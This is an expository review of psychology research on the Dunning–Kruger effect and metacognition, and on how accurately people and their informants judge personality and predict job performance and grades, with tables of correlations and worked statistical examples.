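McIntosh, Fowler and colleagues (2019), in *Wise Up*, directly tested people's insight into their own performance, using tasks that need no special knowledge. Participants pointed at a dot or, after a delay, showed where it had been. The researchers measured their skill in a first block of trials. In a second block, they judged after every attempt whether they had hit the target.

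Less skilled people were worse at judging their own attempts, as the dual-burden account predicts, but this contributed little to the Dunning–Kruger pattern. In a second experiment, researchers adjusted the difficulty for each person so that everyone succeeded about equally often. Less skilled people were still worse judges, but the pattern disappeared, which would not be expected if poor insight alone made people overestimate themselves.

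#### The matrix puzzles

Because critics could object that pointing at dots is unlike grammar or logic, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues used puzzles for *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022). The study was a registered report, so they fixed their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. They tested 151 students and graduates, mostly from Edinburgh. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and participants chose which of two candidates filled the gap. They had 17 seconds to study the grid.

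Participants first attempted 48 puzzles that measured their skill. They then attempted 90 more, rating their confidence after each from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). Afterwards, they estimated their score and their rank among 100 Edinburgh students. The table shows how three measures of metacognition correlated with performance on the 90 puzzles.

| Measure | Correlation with performance | Confidence interval |
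|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | .66 | .50 to .80 |
| Efficiency | −.13 | −.29 to .05 |
| Bias | .30 | .13 to .45 |

Low scorers were much worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But once the researchers allowed for how much each person knew, low scorers used their information as well as anyone else. They were also less confident than high scorers. The poorest performers' average confidence was about 2.3, the same as top performers' average on puzzles they got wrong.

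The result for efficiency is the least certain. Efficiency is a ratio with performance as the denominator, so chance errors in measuring performance lower its correlation with performance and could hide a modest positive link. But *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* (2022) reports similar results for other tasks. Metacognitive ability correlated at −.06 with the share of correct answers on general knowledge questions and at .15 on a recognition test, and both correlations could be due to chance.

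The confidence figures are also open to dispute, because the poorest performers barely beat guessing and arguably should have rated their confidence near 1 instead of 2.3. The researchers answer that people may avoid the bottom of the scale because it seems to mean being sure the answer is wrong. That is plausible, but a scale with verbal labels can't show at what point a rating becomes overconfident.

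#### What drives the overestimates

Low insight could still cause overestimation, so the team ran a path analysis, which splits a correlation into the routes that might produce it. Less skilled people overestimated themselves more, as usual. For ranks, the total effect of skill on overestimation was −.54, made up of −.68 through performance and +.14 through metacognition. For scores, it was −.30, made up of −.45 and +.15. Differences in metacognition therefore slightly weakened the pattern.

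The researchers concluded that these results refute the dual-burden account and attributed the pattern to regression to the mean combined with general optimism or pessimism.

The route through performance is partly arithmetic, because overestimation is the estimate minus the performance score. That route would be strong whenever estimates rose less steeply than scores, for whatever reason. The evidence against the dual-burden account is therefore the sign of the route through insight. If poor insight inflated low scorers' estimates, that route should have strengthened the pattern.

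In an unplanned analysis, the researchers removed metacognition from the model entirely and reported an overwhelmingly better fit, as judged by AIC, an index on which lower is better. AIC fell by roughly 1,270 to 1,440 for each measure they removed, whichever measure it was. It probably fell because the smaller models had fewer measures to account for, so this comparison adds little to the planned analysis.

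The students' score estimates are also a weak test of the account, because students underestimated themselves on average. They improved a lot with practice and reached 77 on a scale where 0 meant pure guessing and 100 meant perfection, but estimated that they had reached 62. High scorers underestimated themselves by more than low scorers overestimated. The students' estimates of their rank are a better test. They placed themselves at the 58th percentile on average, with low performers overestimating their rank and high performers underestimating it, as in the familiar Dunning–Kruger pattern.

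### Knowledge tests and real exams

The Edinburgh group has since found lower confidence among low scorers on factual questions. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, gave 537 British adults 30 true-or-false questions about viruses, vaccines and probability. Bias, the general tendency to report high confidence, correlated at .26 with knowledge. The fitted line put bias at 2.0 on a four-point scale for the lowest scorer (28 percent correct) and 2.7 for the highest (97 percent). People at every level of knowledge were about equally unsure of their wrong answers, but the more knowledgeable were surer of their right ones.

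In a study by Claessens and colleagues, 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid and rated their own knowledge out of 10. The bottom quarter got about 35 percent right and the top quarter about 55 percent, but the average self-rating was close to 7 at every level of performance. Low scorers therefore overestimated themselves the most. Yet when asked about each answer separately, they were considerably less certain than high scorers.

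Two studies led by Mariana Coutinho in the United Arab Emirates suggest that low scorers are unaware of their errors. In *Unskilled and unaware*, Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024) asked 653 students to estimate their mark on a real course quiz and rate their confidence in the estimate from 1 to 5.

| | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Actual mark | 47 | 89 |
| Estimated mark | 71 | 86 |
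| How sure of the estimate | 3.2 | 3.9 |

Low scorers were less confident in their estimates than high scorers were. But the people with the least accurate estimates were the most confident among low scorers and the least confident among high scorers. The researchers took this as a sign that low scorers don't know that their estimates are wrong.

Both results could arise because, in every quarter of the class, students who gave themselves higher marks were more confident in them. A higher estimate usually means a bigger error for low scorers and a smaller one for high scorers, who tended to underestimate themselves. The link between confidence and error would therefore reverse between the two groups even if all the students judged themselves in the same way.

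The second study is preliminary. Coutinho and two colleagues presented it as a poster at a conference in Barcelona in May 2026. Its main title, *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, is the same as that of Dunning's earlier review. They gave 383 undergraduates a 20-question English test and had them judge their accuracy on each question. Low performers were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers, which the researchers take as support for the dual-burden account. This pattern would match the second student in the first table. It would conflict with the Edinburgh results only if low performers were also about as confident as high performers.

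### Errors about oneself and errors about others

Ehrlinger and colleagues estimated how much of the error in how people ranked themselves came from misjudging their own performance and how much from misjudging others'. The Alberta School of Business' *Predicting One's Performance* describes two field studies by Engeler and Häubl (2021). People who wrongly expected to beat the average mostly overestimated their own performance, while those who wrongly expected to fall short of it tended to misjudge other people's.

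Dunning describes these results as consistent with the original theory, and they do show that low performers' misjudgments were mostly about themselves. But the participants were predicting how they would do and had no answers to check yet, so the results can't show whether low performers are bad at recognizing their wrong answers.

A general tendency to expect high scores might also produce the asymmetry. If people expect everyone to do well, low performers will greatly overestimate their own scores, while high performers will estimate their own scores about correctly and overestimate other people's.

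### Twin studies

Researchers have used twin studies to examine whether differences in self-judgement are partly genetic. They compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in self-judgement, genes probably contribute. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences.

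A study in the journal *Intelligence*, whose abstract appears in the forum discussion *Do deniers of the Dunning-Kruger Effect thereby exhibit the DK Effect?*, applied this method to 920 American twins. The difference between self-rated and measured intelligence (self-rating minus IQ) was about 44 percent heritable overall, about 30 percent in the lower IQ quarters and over 75 percent in the highest. The researchers suggest that this pattern may support metacognition as the mechanism behind the Dunning–Kruger effect, although the effect was weak in their data.

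The outcome, self-rating minus IQ, is a poor measure of metacognition because it contains IQ. Medical Xpress' *Metacognitive abilities like reading the emotions and attitudes of others* (2024) quotes a researcher who puts the heritability of intelligence at 50 to 80 percent. If genes had no influence on how people rate themselves, and self-ratings were unrelated to IQ but equally spread out, the difference would still have a heritability of 25 to 40 percent. The figures for the separate quarters are hard to interpret because each comes from only about 230 people and IQ varies less within a quarter than in the whole sample.

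*Heritability of different measures of overconfidence* (Tymula, 2025) reports lower figures for other measures, with a heritability of 19 percent for overestimating one's performance and 17 percent for overestimating one's rank, among 1,120 twins. The twin study that Medical Xpress describes tested metacognition more directly. Participants judged which way a cluster of dots was moving and rated their confidence, according to Neuroscience News' *Environment Shapes Emotional Cognitive Abilities More Than Genes*. Family environment seemed to matter more than genes. None of these findings shows whether poor insight causes low scorers to overestimate themselves.

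### Why the findings conflict

Part of the conflict is about definitions. The dual-burden account claims that low performers are worse at recognizing their mistakes, and that this makes them overestimate themselves. The Edinburgh studies support the first claim, and Jansen's results fit it. The Edinburgh researchers consider that claim uninteresting, because anyone with less information will be a worse judge, so they looked for a further deficit in how low performers use what they know. Kruger and Dunning's account doesn't require this deficit, since a student who has never learned a grammar rule can't notice breaking it, however efficiently they use the rest of their knowledge. The finding on efficiency therefore weakens the account only slightly, and the path analysis, which concerns the second claim, weakens it much more.

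Some of the remaining differences come from how confidence is measured. Claessens' hospital visitors look overconfident when they rate their knowledge as a whole and suitably unsure when they rate single answers. Neither scale can be compared directly with the share of right answers. Percentages can, because someone who says they are 80 percent sure of each of 20 answers should get about 16 right if their confidence is accurate. Dunning's team used percentages in its questions about compound interest, where people who applied a wrong rule were confident in their wrong answers.

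The task probably matters too. When questions use abstract shapes and a time limit, people can often tell that they are guessing. Grammar and finance have tempting wrong rules, as did the 1999 card puzzles, where ten minutes of training made low scorers lower their estimates. The Edinburgh researchers accept that such rules can make people confidently wrong, but consider these cases exceptions. Their virus questions included some common misconceptions, such as that antibiotics kill viruses, and low scorers were still less confident overall, but an average over 30 questions could hide a few confident mistakes. A better test would give the same people questions with and without a tempting wrong rule, and ask them to rate their confidence in each answer as a percentage.

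## What the self knows and what other people know

Most people assume that people know themselves better than anyone else knows them. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl (2008) asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, how accurately people can judge how often they do 25 everyday things, such as arguing or watching television, and how accurately they can judge this for someone they know well. The residents rated people as better judges of themselves on all 25, with laughing the only near tie. Psychologists often make the same assumption. In one leading journal, 70 percent of the personality studies published in 2003 used only self-ratings.

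### How a multi-rater study works

In a multi-rater study, a person fills in a questionnaire about themselves and names several people who know them well. These informants answer the same questions about the person in private, because they may soften their answers if they expect the person to read them. The researcher usually averages the informants' answers to reduce the effect of any one informant's odd impressions. The researcher then compares both the self-rating and the informants' average with a third source, such as an ability test or film of the person's behaviour.

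Self–other agreement is the correlation between self-ratings and informants' ratings. It shows how much the two have in common, but not who is right when they differ. Even close agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since a married couple can share a mistaken belief about one of them.

Whether self-ratings or informants' ratings seem more accurate can depend on what they are checked against. In a laboratory study that Vazire and Mehl describe, informants' ratings correlated at .44 with observed behaviour, and self-ratings at .28. In another study, people predicted events in their own lives, such as forgetting an appointment, better than those close to them did. But the researchers learned what had happened by asking the people themselves six months later, so a mistaken self-image could have shaped both the predictions and the reports. Observing behaviour in a laboratory avoids this problem, though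 people may act differently there than at home.

### How far self and others agree

In *An Other Perspective on Personality*, Connelly and Ones (2010) combined 263 samples in which others had rated about 44,000 people. Many studies averaged ratings from several informants, which raises the correlation, so they converted every result to the value expected from a single informant.

| Trait | Self and one informant, raw | Self and one informant, corrected | Self and unlimited informants, estimated | Two informants, raw |
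|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .41 | .51 | .77 | .43 |
| Conscientiousness | .37 | .50 | .82 | .36 |
| Emotional stability | .34 | .43 | .72 | .33 |
| Openness | .34 | .45 | .79 | .32 |
| Agreeableness | .29 | .39 | .71 | .32 |

The corrected column adjusts for variation in people's answers from one occasion to the next. The column for unlimited informants also removes the quirks of each informant's view, to estimate how well self-ratings would match the average of a very large number of informants. These estimates are less certain than the raw figures. For openness as rated by people who share a home, the same method gives .99, which is hard to believe.

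In the raw figures, a person agrees with an informant about as well as two informants agree with each other. The last column includes many strangers, so friends give a fairer comparison. Friends agreed slightly better with each other than with the person on every trait except conscientiousness, where agreement was .37 between friends and .38 with the person.

Self-ratings and other people's ratings agree most on extraversion, because outgoing behaviour is easy to see, and least on agreeableness, because it carries a strong value judgement. *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* traces this pattern to work by John and Robins, who found more agreement on traits that are easier to observe and less evaluative.

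Adding informants helps a lot because each has a partly private view. Friends' ratings of extraversion correlate at .46 with each other and at .40 with self-ratings. Averaging three friends should raise the second figure:

.40 × √(3 ÷ (1 + 2 × .46)) = .50

Connelly and Ones calculate that, even for extraversion, it takes ratings from five family members or friends to get an average with a reliability above .80. For a trait on which informants agree at .30, it takes ten.

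Zola, Condon and Revelle (2021), in *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, report much higher agreement. They invited people who had taken a free online personality test to ask others to rate them, and collected 1,554 informant reports on 921 people. Self-ratings and informants' ratings correlated at .63 to .72 on four of the five broad traits and at .42 on openness. The abstract doesn't label these figures as raw or corrected, but they are almost certainly corrected for noise and should be compared with the corrected columns in the table. Informants agreed with each other at only .29 to .35, and there were fewer than two per person on average, so by the attenuation formula even a perfect self-rating would correlate with their ratings at no more than about .64 to .69. The people who took part were more open and agreeable than other users of the test.

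### Whether people flatter themselves more than others flatter them

On average, self-ratings of personality are about as favourable as informants' ratings, even though most people rate themselves above average. Kim, Di Domenico and Connelly (2019), in *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, compared the averages in 152 samples with 33,033 people and found a mean gap of .038 standard deviations across the five broad traits. A moderate gap appeared only when the raters were strangers, which Kim, Di Domenico and Connelly take as a sign that people are critical of those they don't know.

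Self-ratings could still be too high, because friends and relatives may be flattering as well. Vazire and Mehl asked students and their informants to compare the student with the average person on a scale where 4 meant average. Students rated their own laughing at 5.41 and informants rated it at 5.24, while both rated crying a little above 3. Overall, the informants' ratings were about as flattering as the students' own. The better-than-average effect is compatible with the lack of a gap between self-ratings and informant ratings if people choose informants who share their good opinion of themselves.

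Comparing averages also assumes that a rating of 4 means the same thing from a friend as from the person being rated. *Do self-reports and informant-ratings measure the same personality constructs?* reports a test of this assumption on 3,253 people. Of 35 personality scales, 28 failed the standard for comparing averages, but 30 met the looser standard for comparing how people rank. The figures on agreement are therefore safer than the figure for the gap between averages.

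### Vazire's model of who knows what

Averages over many traits could hide a pattern in which people judge some of their own traits better than their friends do, and friends judge others better. *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) proposed the self–other knowledge asymmetry (SOKA) model, which uses two properties of a trait to predict whether the person or others will judge it better.

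Observability is how easily others can see a trait. People feel their own anxiety directly, while friends see only its outward signs, so people should have the advantage in judging their own hard-to-see traits. Evaluativeness is how much it matters socially to have a trait. People have much more at stake in believing that they are clever than in believing that a friend is, so others should have the advantage on strongly valued traits. Vazire and Carlson describe the two resulting kinds of blind spot as lack of information and motivated distortion.

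| | Easy for others to see | Hard for others to see |
|---|---|---|
| Carries little value judgement | Self and others about equal (talkative) | Self (anxious) |
| Carries a strong value judgement | Others (funny) | Very close others, probably (insecure) |

The last cell is the least certain. In a discussion published by the National Humanities Center (2010), Vazire wrote that strangers and even friends have trouble detecting such traits, and that very close others are probably the best judges. Vazire's list of these traits includes intelligence, although friends are supposed to have the advantage in judging it.

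In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire points out that motives distort self-views in many directions. Some people belittle themselves while others boast, which adds noise to self-ratings without necessarily raising their average. The model doesn't imply that people always overrate themselves on valued traits.

#### The laboratory test

Vazire tested the model on 165 people, who rated themselves and were each rated by four friends and up to four strangers. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), participants took an IQ test and joined a group discussion with no appointed leader, which let the researchers see who took charge. They also gave a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, in a cramped room, while stern-looking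 experimenters filmed them.

Self-ratings were the most accurate for traits such as anxiety, and friends' ratings were the most accurate for intellectual traits such as intelligence and creativity. For extraversion, ratings by the person, their friends and strangers were about equally accurate, as the model predicts for a trait that everyone can see.

Writing for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire explains why friends judged people's intelligence and looks more accurately than people judged their own. Friends' ratings were more biased, as they were often more favourable than self-ratings, but friends still rated the more intelligent and better-looking people higher. Self-ratings were noisier, running too high for some people and too low for others, and had almost no relationship to reality.

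The finding that people have almost no idea of their own intelligence is out of line with the usual correlation of about .30. If the true correlation in this group were also .30, a sample of 165 would normally give a correlation between .15 and .43. Friends' advantage in judging intelligence may therefore be smaller in other groups. Another reason for caution is that Zola and colleagues' informants did not agree significantly with each other about how intelligent a person was. Informants who disagree can't all be accurate, but many people in that study had only one informant, so there were fewer pairs to compare.

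#### Later tests

Vazire herself called the laboratory evidence preliminary in a project report published on Grantome, a database of research grants. Later tests support parts of the model.

*Believing in one's abilities* sums up a series of studies by Neubauer, Hofer and colleagues, who compared self-ratings with others' ratings of six abilities. Others often judged a person's verbal intelligence better than the person did, which fits the model. Both the person and others often had some insight into the person's numerical intelligence and creativity. People knew more than others did about their own intrapersonal abilities (understanding oneself) and interpersonal abilities (dealing with other people).

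The result for dealing with other people fits the model poorly, because others can observe this skill and most people would like to be good at it. The result for numerical ability suggests that feedback, which the model leaves out, also matters.

Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, checked ratings against two days of sound recordings from 87 people. Self-ratings and informants' ratings both showed some validity on most traits, but strangers' ratings did only for extraversion. The effects were modest. A correlation of .20 among 87 people could easily be .40 or zero in the wider population, so a study of this size can't reliably show which of two similarly accurate judges is better.

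### Recordings of daily life

Vazire and Mehl had already used sound recordings to avoid the weaknesses of laboratory behaviour and diaries. In the second part of their 2008 study, 80 students rated how much they did various things compared with the average person. Friends, parents and partners gave 182 ratings of the same students. The students then carried a small recorder, with a microphone on their collar, from Friday to Tuesday. It recorded 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes, and the students couldn't tell when it was recording.

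Research assistants listened to the clips and noted where each student was and what they were doing. The average student produced 300 usable clips, or about two and a half hours of sound. The researchers dropped those that the recorder captured badly, such as sleeping and playing sports, which left 20 behaviours.

| Behaviour | Self-rating and recordings | Informants' average and recordings |
|---|---|---|
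| Watching television | .55 | .39 |
| Listening to music | .40 | .34 |
| Talking on the phone | .37 | .40 |
| Arguing | .28 | −.05 |
| Being with other people | .14 | .36 |
| Being outdoors | .11 | .05 |
| Attending class | .07 | .33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −.06 | .25 |
| Mean of all 20 behaviours | .26 | .26 |

Self-ratings and informant ratings were equally accurate on average. Averaging several informants' ratings might have given informants an unfair advantage, so Vazire and Mehl also tested a single friend's rating, and the mean correlation fell only to .23. Combining self-ratings with informant ratings gave a mean correlation of .33, because each contained some accurate information that the other lacked.

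Two problems lower the correlation of .26, both for the students' own ratings and for those of people who had known them for years. Two and a half hours of sound is a small sample of anyone's life, and each rater has to imagine their own "average person" for comparison. Many informants were also parents or friends from the student's home town, who didn't see the student during the days of recording.

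The results for single behaviours are less reliable than the averages. Only three of the 20 gaps between self-ratings and informants' ratings were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Students judged how much they argued more accurately than informants did, but the assistants heard arguing in only 0.2 percent of clips. That is less than one clip per student, so a few arguments could have produced the result.

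Vazire and Mehl also tested whether some kinds of behaviour were easier to judge than others. Informants were more accurate about desirable behaviours, which is loosely in line with the model Vazire published two years later. How observable a behaviour was made no significant difference to the accuracy of self-ratings or informant ratings, which doesn't support the other half of the model. The researchers considered the analysis inconclusive because it covered only 20 behaviours, all of which a microphone can pick up, and recordings seldom show subtler things such as whether someone is being kind.

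### Predicting one's own generosity

Kindness is a good place to look for motivated blind spots, since nearly everyone would like to think of themselves as generous. People typically believe they are more likely than their peers to do selfless things. In *Feeling "holier than thou"* (2000), Epley and Dunning start from the observation that people who believe this might be too optimistic about themselves or too cynical about everybody else.

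Researchers have asked people to predict whether they and their peers will give to charity, cooperate with a partner in an experiment or vote in an election, and then given them the opportunity to act. The researchers reported in The Psychologist that people predict their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own. The error therefore lies mostly in people's flattering view of themselves. They have a fairly realistic idea of how generous others are, but seem not to apply it to themselves.

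One likely reason is that people judge themselves partly by their intentions, which they know, and judge others by what people usually do. Someone who means to give may not allow for being in a hurry on the day. Access to one's own thoughts, which, according to the model, helps people judge their own anxiety, would then make them worse at predicting their own generosity.

These experiments measure something different from the multi-rater studies. Suppose that 80 of 100 students say they will donate, that on average they expect 50 of the 100 to do so, and that 45 actually donate. The students overestimated the number of donors by 35 when predicting their own behavior and by only 5 when predicting their peers'. But if all 45 donors had said they would donate, the self-predictions would still help distinguish donors from non-donors, because more than half of those who said yes gave money and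 none of those who said no did. The estimate of 50 in 100 gives no information about any particular student. Similarly, knowing that people in general are less generous than they claim is not enough to judge how generous a particular friend is.

### What informants cannot see

Informants vary widely in how well they know the person, and Connelly and Ones found large differences between them. The table shows raw correlations between self-ratings and ratings by a single informant of each kind.

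| Trait | Family | Friends | Work colleagues | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .48 | .40 | .24 | .22 |
| Conscientiousness | .42 | .38 | .18 | .13 |
| Emotional stability | .43 | .33 | .14 | .08 |
| Openness | .43 | .37 | .20 | .12 |
| Agreeableness | .37 | .29 | .23 | .09 |

#### Private thoughts

Strangers' ratings of a person's emotional stability hardly agree with the person's own, and colleagues' ratings agree only slightly more, although many colleagues see the person every working day. Few people tell colleagues about their worries, or about their views on religion and politics, which are closely related to openness. Connelly and Ones conclude that closeness matters much more than the amount of contact.

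Adding more strangers would not solve the problem. The estimate for an unlimited number of strangers is only .22 for emotional stability, compared with .80 for family. Averaging cancels out errors that differ between raters, but it can't supply information that none of them has.

Strangers also agree with each other more than they agree with the person they are rating. Their ratings of emotional stability correlate at .23 with each other and at .08 with self-ratings. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because strangers usually watch the same brief scene and may share stereotypes about how a nervous person looks. They may still have noticed something real that the person misses.

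#### Behaviour in other settings

Each informant sees the person only in certain settings. Two colleagues may know and agree on how someone behaves in meetings, yet both be wrong about how that person behaves at home.

Parents have usually known the person longest, but their ratings of extraversion correlate with self-ratings at .36, compared with .50 for spouses. Connelly and Ones suggest that parents seldom see their grown children among friends and may still be describing the child they remember. They may also overlook their children's faults.

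Living with someone can make up for a short acquaintance. Kurtz and Sherker studied roommates who had not known each other before moving in together. After two weeks, self-ratings and roommates' ratings agreed only modestly on every trait except conscientiousness. By the fifteenth week, agreement had risen to about the level seen with ratings by friends and family. Agreement didn't depend on how well the roommates got along, so seeing someone in private may matter more than liking them.

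#### Neutrality

Informants who know a person well are seldom neutral about them. This affects ratings of agreeableness most, because how kind someone seems depends partly on how they treat the rater. When two family members rate the same relative, their ratings correlate at only .25 for agreeableness, compared with .45 for extraversion. Connelly and Ones think that raters partly report how much they like the person.

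Informants' fondness distorts results less when it raises everyone's ratings equally, as friends' generous ratings of intelligence suggest, because people's ranking stays the same. It distorts them more when some people have devoted friends and others have critical ones. This is hard to detect because people usually choose their own informants. Of the 182 informants in Vazire and Mehl's study, only two were former partners of the student and one was a former friend.

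## When informants predict outcomes better than self-ratings

Informants have an incomplete view of the people they rate, but their ratings usually predict performance at school or work better than self-ratings do.

### Grades and job performance

Connelly and Ones collected studies in which informants rated someone's personality and an independent source supplied the person's grades or a rating of their job performance. They took the matching correlations for self-ratings from earlier meta-analyses. The table shows how well one self-rating, one informant's rating and the two together predict each outcome. The figures are corrected for measurement error in the outcome but not in the personality ratings.

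| Trait | Job: self | Job: informant | Job: both | Grades: self | Grades: informant | Grades: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .20 | .29 | .31 | .18 | .41 | .41 |
| Emotional stability | .11 | .17 | .19 | .00 | .27 | .29 |
| Openness | .04 | .22 | .22 | .08 | .18 | .18 |
| Agreeableness | .11 | .17 | .18 | .05 | .01 | .05 |
| Extraversion | .11 | .11 | .14 | −.02 | .35 | .39 |

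Informants predicted outcomes better than self-ratings in eight of the ten comparisons, but the gain for a single trait is modest. Someone in the upper half for self-rated conscientiousness has a 56 percent chance of being in the upper half for job performance, and an informant's rating raises that to 59 percent.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The job figures for informants come from only six or seven samples with fewer than 1,200 people, while those for self-ratings come from at least 143 samples per trait. The two sets of studies also covered different people in different jobs. However, the earlier meta-analysis adjusted its self-rating figures upwards because employers hire only some applicants, and Connelly and Ones lacked the data to do the same for informants. Before any correction, conscientiousness correlated with job performance at .12 for self-ratings and .23 for informant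 ratings.

Informants' advantage in predicting grades depends partly on which self-rating data they are compared with. The table uses a 2009 meta-analysis, but one from 1992 found correlations with grades of .25 for self-rated conscientiousness and .22 for self-rated emotional stability. Compared with the 1992 figures, informants are only slightly ahead on emotional stability.

The .35 correlation for extraversion is odd, since outgoing students don't obviously get better grades. The strongest correlations came from studies in which the informant was a school principal, a referee or an interviewer, while friends' and classmates' ratings had much lower and sometimes negative correlations with grades. Connelly and Ones suspect that students who are lively and confident with a principal are often pursuing success, and that principals' ratings of extraversion therefore partly measure conscientiousness.

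Oh, Wang and Mount (2011) also pooled studies of job performance in *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*, and found that informants' ratings of all five traits predicted it better than self-ratings did. The University of Iowa (2013), where Mount worked, reported that they analysed 15 studies and that the informants' correlations were twice as strong. The two meta-analyses drew on the same small literature at about the same time, so they probably share several studies and are not fully independent.

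Some accounts exaggerate the gap. Wihler, Blickle and colleagues (2022) write in *An integrative approach to more nuanced estimates of personality–job–performance relations* that informants' coefficients are nine times as high as those for self-ratings. In Connelly and Ones' results, this is true only for openness, and only when comparing an unlimited number of informants (.45) with a self-rating corrected for noise (.05). For conscientiousness, the same comparison gives .55 and .23.

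### What a second rating adds

Oh and his colleagues also found that informants' ratings improved predictions based on self-ratings, but self-ratings did not meaningfully improve predictions based on informants' ratings. This is a question of incremental validity, or what a second measure adds once a researcher already has the first. Three correlations settle it: between self-ratings and the outcome (s), between informants' ratings and the outcome (i), and between the two kinds of rating (c). The share of the differences in the outcome that both ratings explain together is:

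R² = (s² + i² − 2 × s × i × c) ÷ (1 − c²)

Suppose that self-ratings correlate at .15 with job performance, informants' ratings at .30, and the two with each other at .45. Then:

R² = (.0225 + .0900 − .0405) ÷ (1 − .2025) = .0903

Self-ratings alone explain 2.25 percent of the differences in performance, informants' ratings alone explain 9.00 percent, and both together explain 9.03 percent. An employer who already has the informants' ratings would predict performance almost no better by adding the applicants' self-ratings.

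The self-rating adds so little because the informants' rating already contains nearly all its predictive value. If the self-rating predicted performance only through what informants already see, its correlation with performance would be .135, which is the informants' correlation with performance (.30) multiplied by the correlation between the two ratings (.45). The actual correlation of .15 is barely higher. If it were .25, the two ratings together would explain 10.7 percent of the variance in performance.

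The combined figures in the table depend on the correlation between the two kinds of rating, and they may understate what self-ratings add. Connelly and Ones used the average correlation between self-ratings and ratings by all kinds of informants, which is .37 for conscientiousness. But the informants in the job studies were mostly colleagues, whose ratings correlate with self-ratings at only .18. Adding the self-rating raises the explained share from 8.4 to 9.4 percent if the correlation is .37, and to 10.7 percent if it is .18. The informant still contributes far more, but a self-rating that takes an applicant five minutes may be worth having.

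A self-rating can improve a prediction even when it has almost no correlation with the outcome. Self-rated extraversion correlates at −.02 with grades, yet adding it to a principal's rating raises the explained share of variance in grades from about 12 to 15 percent. Among students whom a principal finds equally outgoing, those who call themselves less outgoing tend to have better grades. The self-rating seems to help separate real sociability from whatever else impressed the principal. This result is calculated from averages of different studies, so it needs testing on one group of students before anyone relies on it.

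### Knowing the person at work or seeing more clearly

Informants may distort their ratings less than people distort their self-ratings, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the informants' advantage. If it did, informants should predict most things better. In seven samples from Connelly and Ones' analysis, with 1,013 people, self-ratings and informant ratings predicted the impression that people made on strangers about equally well. For conscientiousness, the correlations were .24 for self-ratings and .25 for informant ratings. Both figures come from the same studies, so differences between samples can't explain the result.

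Deliberate distortion also seems rare when nothing is at stake. Connelly and Ones describe a 1998 study in which Robert McCrae and colleagues had couples rate themselves and each other, then interviewed them about the items on which they disagreed. Usually the partners had understood the item differently or had different occasions in mind, and they almost never attributed a disagreement to faking. This suggests that a self-rating is like a rating from one more informant, with its own errors and no special authority.

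Another explanation is that informants had seen the relevant behaviour. The raters in the job studies were mostly colleagues, while people rating themselves think of their whole lives. Someone who is careful at work and chaotic at home may rate themselves in between. If this is the reason, adding "at work" to every self-report item should improve predictions, but Connelly and Ones describe the evidence for such wording as mixed.

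Connelly and Hülsheger (2012), in *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?*, examined why informants predict job performance better by including some who had never seen the person at work. They collected ratings of 97 people from 291 raters. Ratings from acquaintances who knew the person only outside work still predicted job performance better than self-ratings did. What only colleagues saw did not improve the prediction beyond what all the raters agreed on, except for openness. Connelly and Hülsheger conclude that informants see a person's traits more clearly than the person does.

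The result needs repeating because the sample had only 97 people. If the true correlation between an acquaintance's rating and performance were .29, samples of this size would usually give correlations between .10 and .46. *Want better employees?* (2012), a University of Toronto press release, describes 111 employees, rated by 106 acquaintances and 102 colleagues. The 97 are probably the people with complete data.

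The study also found that people who overestimated their own agreeableness and conscientiousness did worse at their jobs. In the press release, Connelly compares them to Michael Scott, the boss in the television comedy *The Office*, who has no idea why his staff are unhappy. Some of this pattern can arise even if a lack of self-knowledge doesn't harm people's work. If overestimation is the self-rating minus the informants' rating, and both ratings are equally spread out, the invented figures above give a correlation between overestimation and performance of (.15 − .30) ÷ √(2 − 2 × .45), or −.14. People often count as overestimators because informants rated them low, and low informant ratings go with poor performance.

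### Trait, reputation and identity

In 2016, Samuel McAbee and Brian Connelly proposed a way to separate what everybody agrees on about a person from what only some raters believe. They called it the trait–reputation–identity model. It needs a self-rating and ratings from at least two informants, and it splits them into four parts:

- Trait is what the self-rating and the informants' ratings have in common.
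- Reputation is what the informants agree on but the person doesn't share.
- Identity is what only the person believes.
- The rest is each informant's own view, along with noise.

The idea resembles the Johari window, a 1955 grid that sorts facts about a person by whether the person knows them and whether others do. Vazire's model uses a similar division to predict whether the person or others will judge a given trait better. The trait–reputation–identity model instead estimates how large each part is and which parts predict an outcome. Loignon et al. (2024) describe a version for leadership, where companies routinely collect "360" ratings of managers from the managers themselves and the people around them.

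If the trait accounts for the same share of the variance in every rating, that share equals the correlation between a self-rating and an informant's rating, because the trait is all the two have in common. Two informants' ratings also share the person's reputation, so subtracting the self-informant correlation from the correlation between the two informants gives the reputation's share.

| Ratings | Self with informant | Informant with informant | Trait | Reputation | One informant's view and noise |
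|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends on extraversion | .40 | .46 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| Colleagues on conscientiousness | .18 | .28 | 18% | 10% | 72% |
| Strangers on emotional stability | .08 | .23 | 8% | 15% | 77% |

The .28 for colleagues follows from Connelly and Ones' corrected and uncorrected correlations with job performance. In practice, researchers fit the model to answers to individual items, which lets them estimate noise separately.

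In this simple version, the trait makes up an equal share of both ratings, so it can't explain why informants predict better. Their advantage must come from something they know that the person doesn't, or from something misleading in the self-rating.

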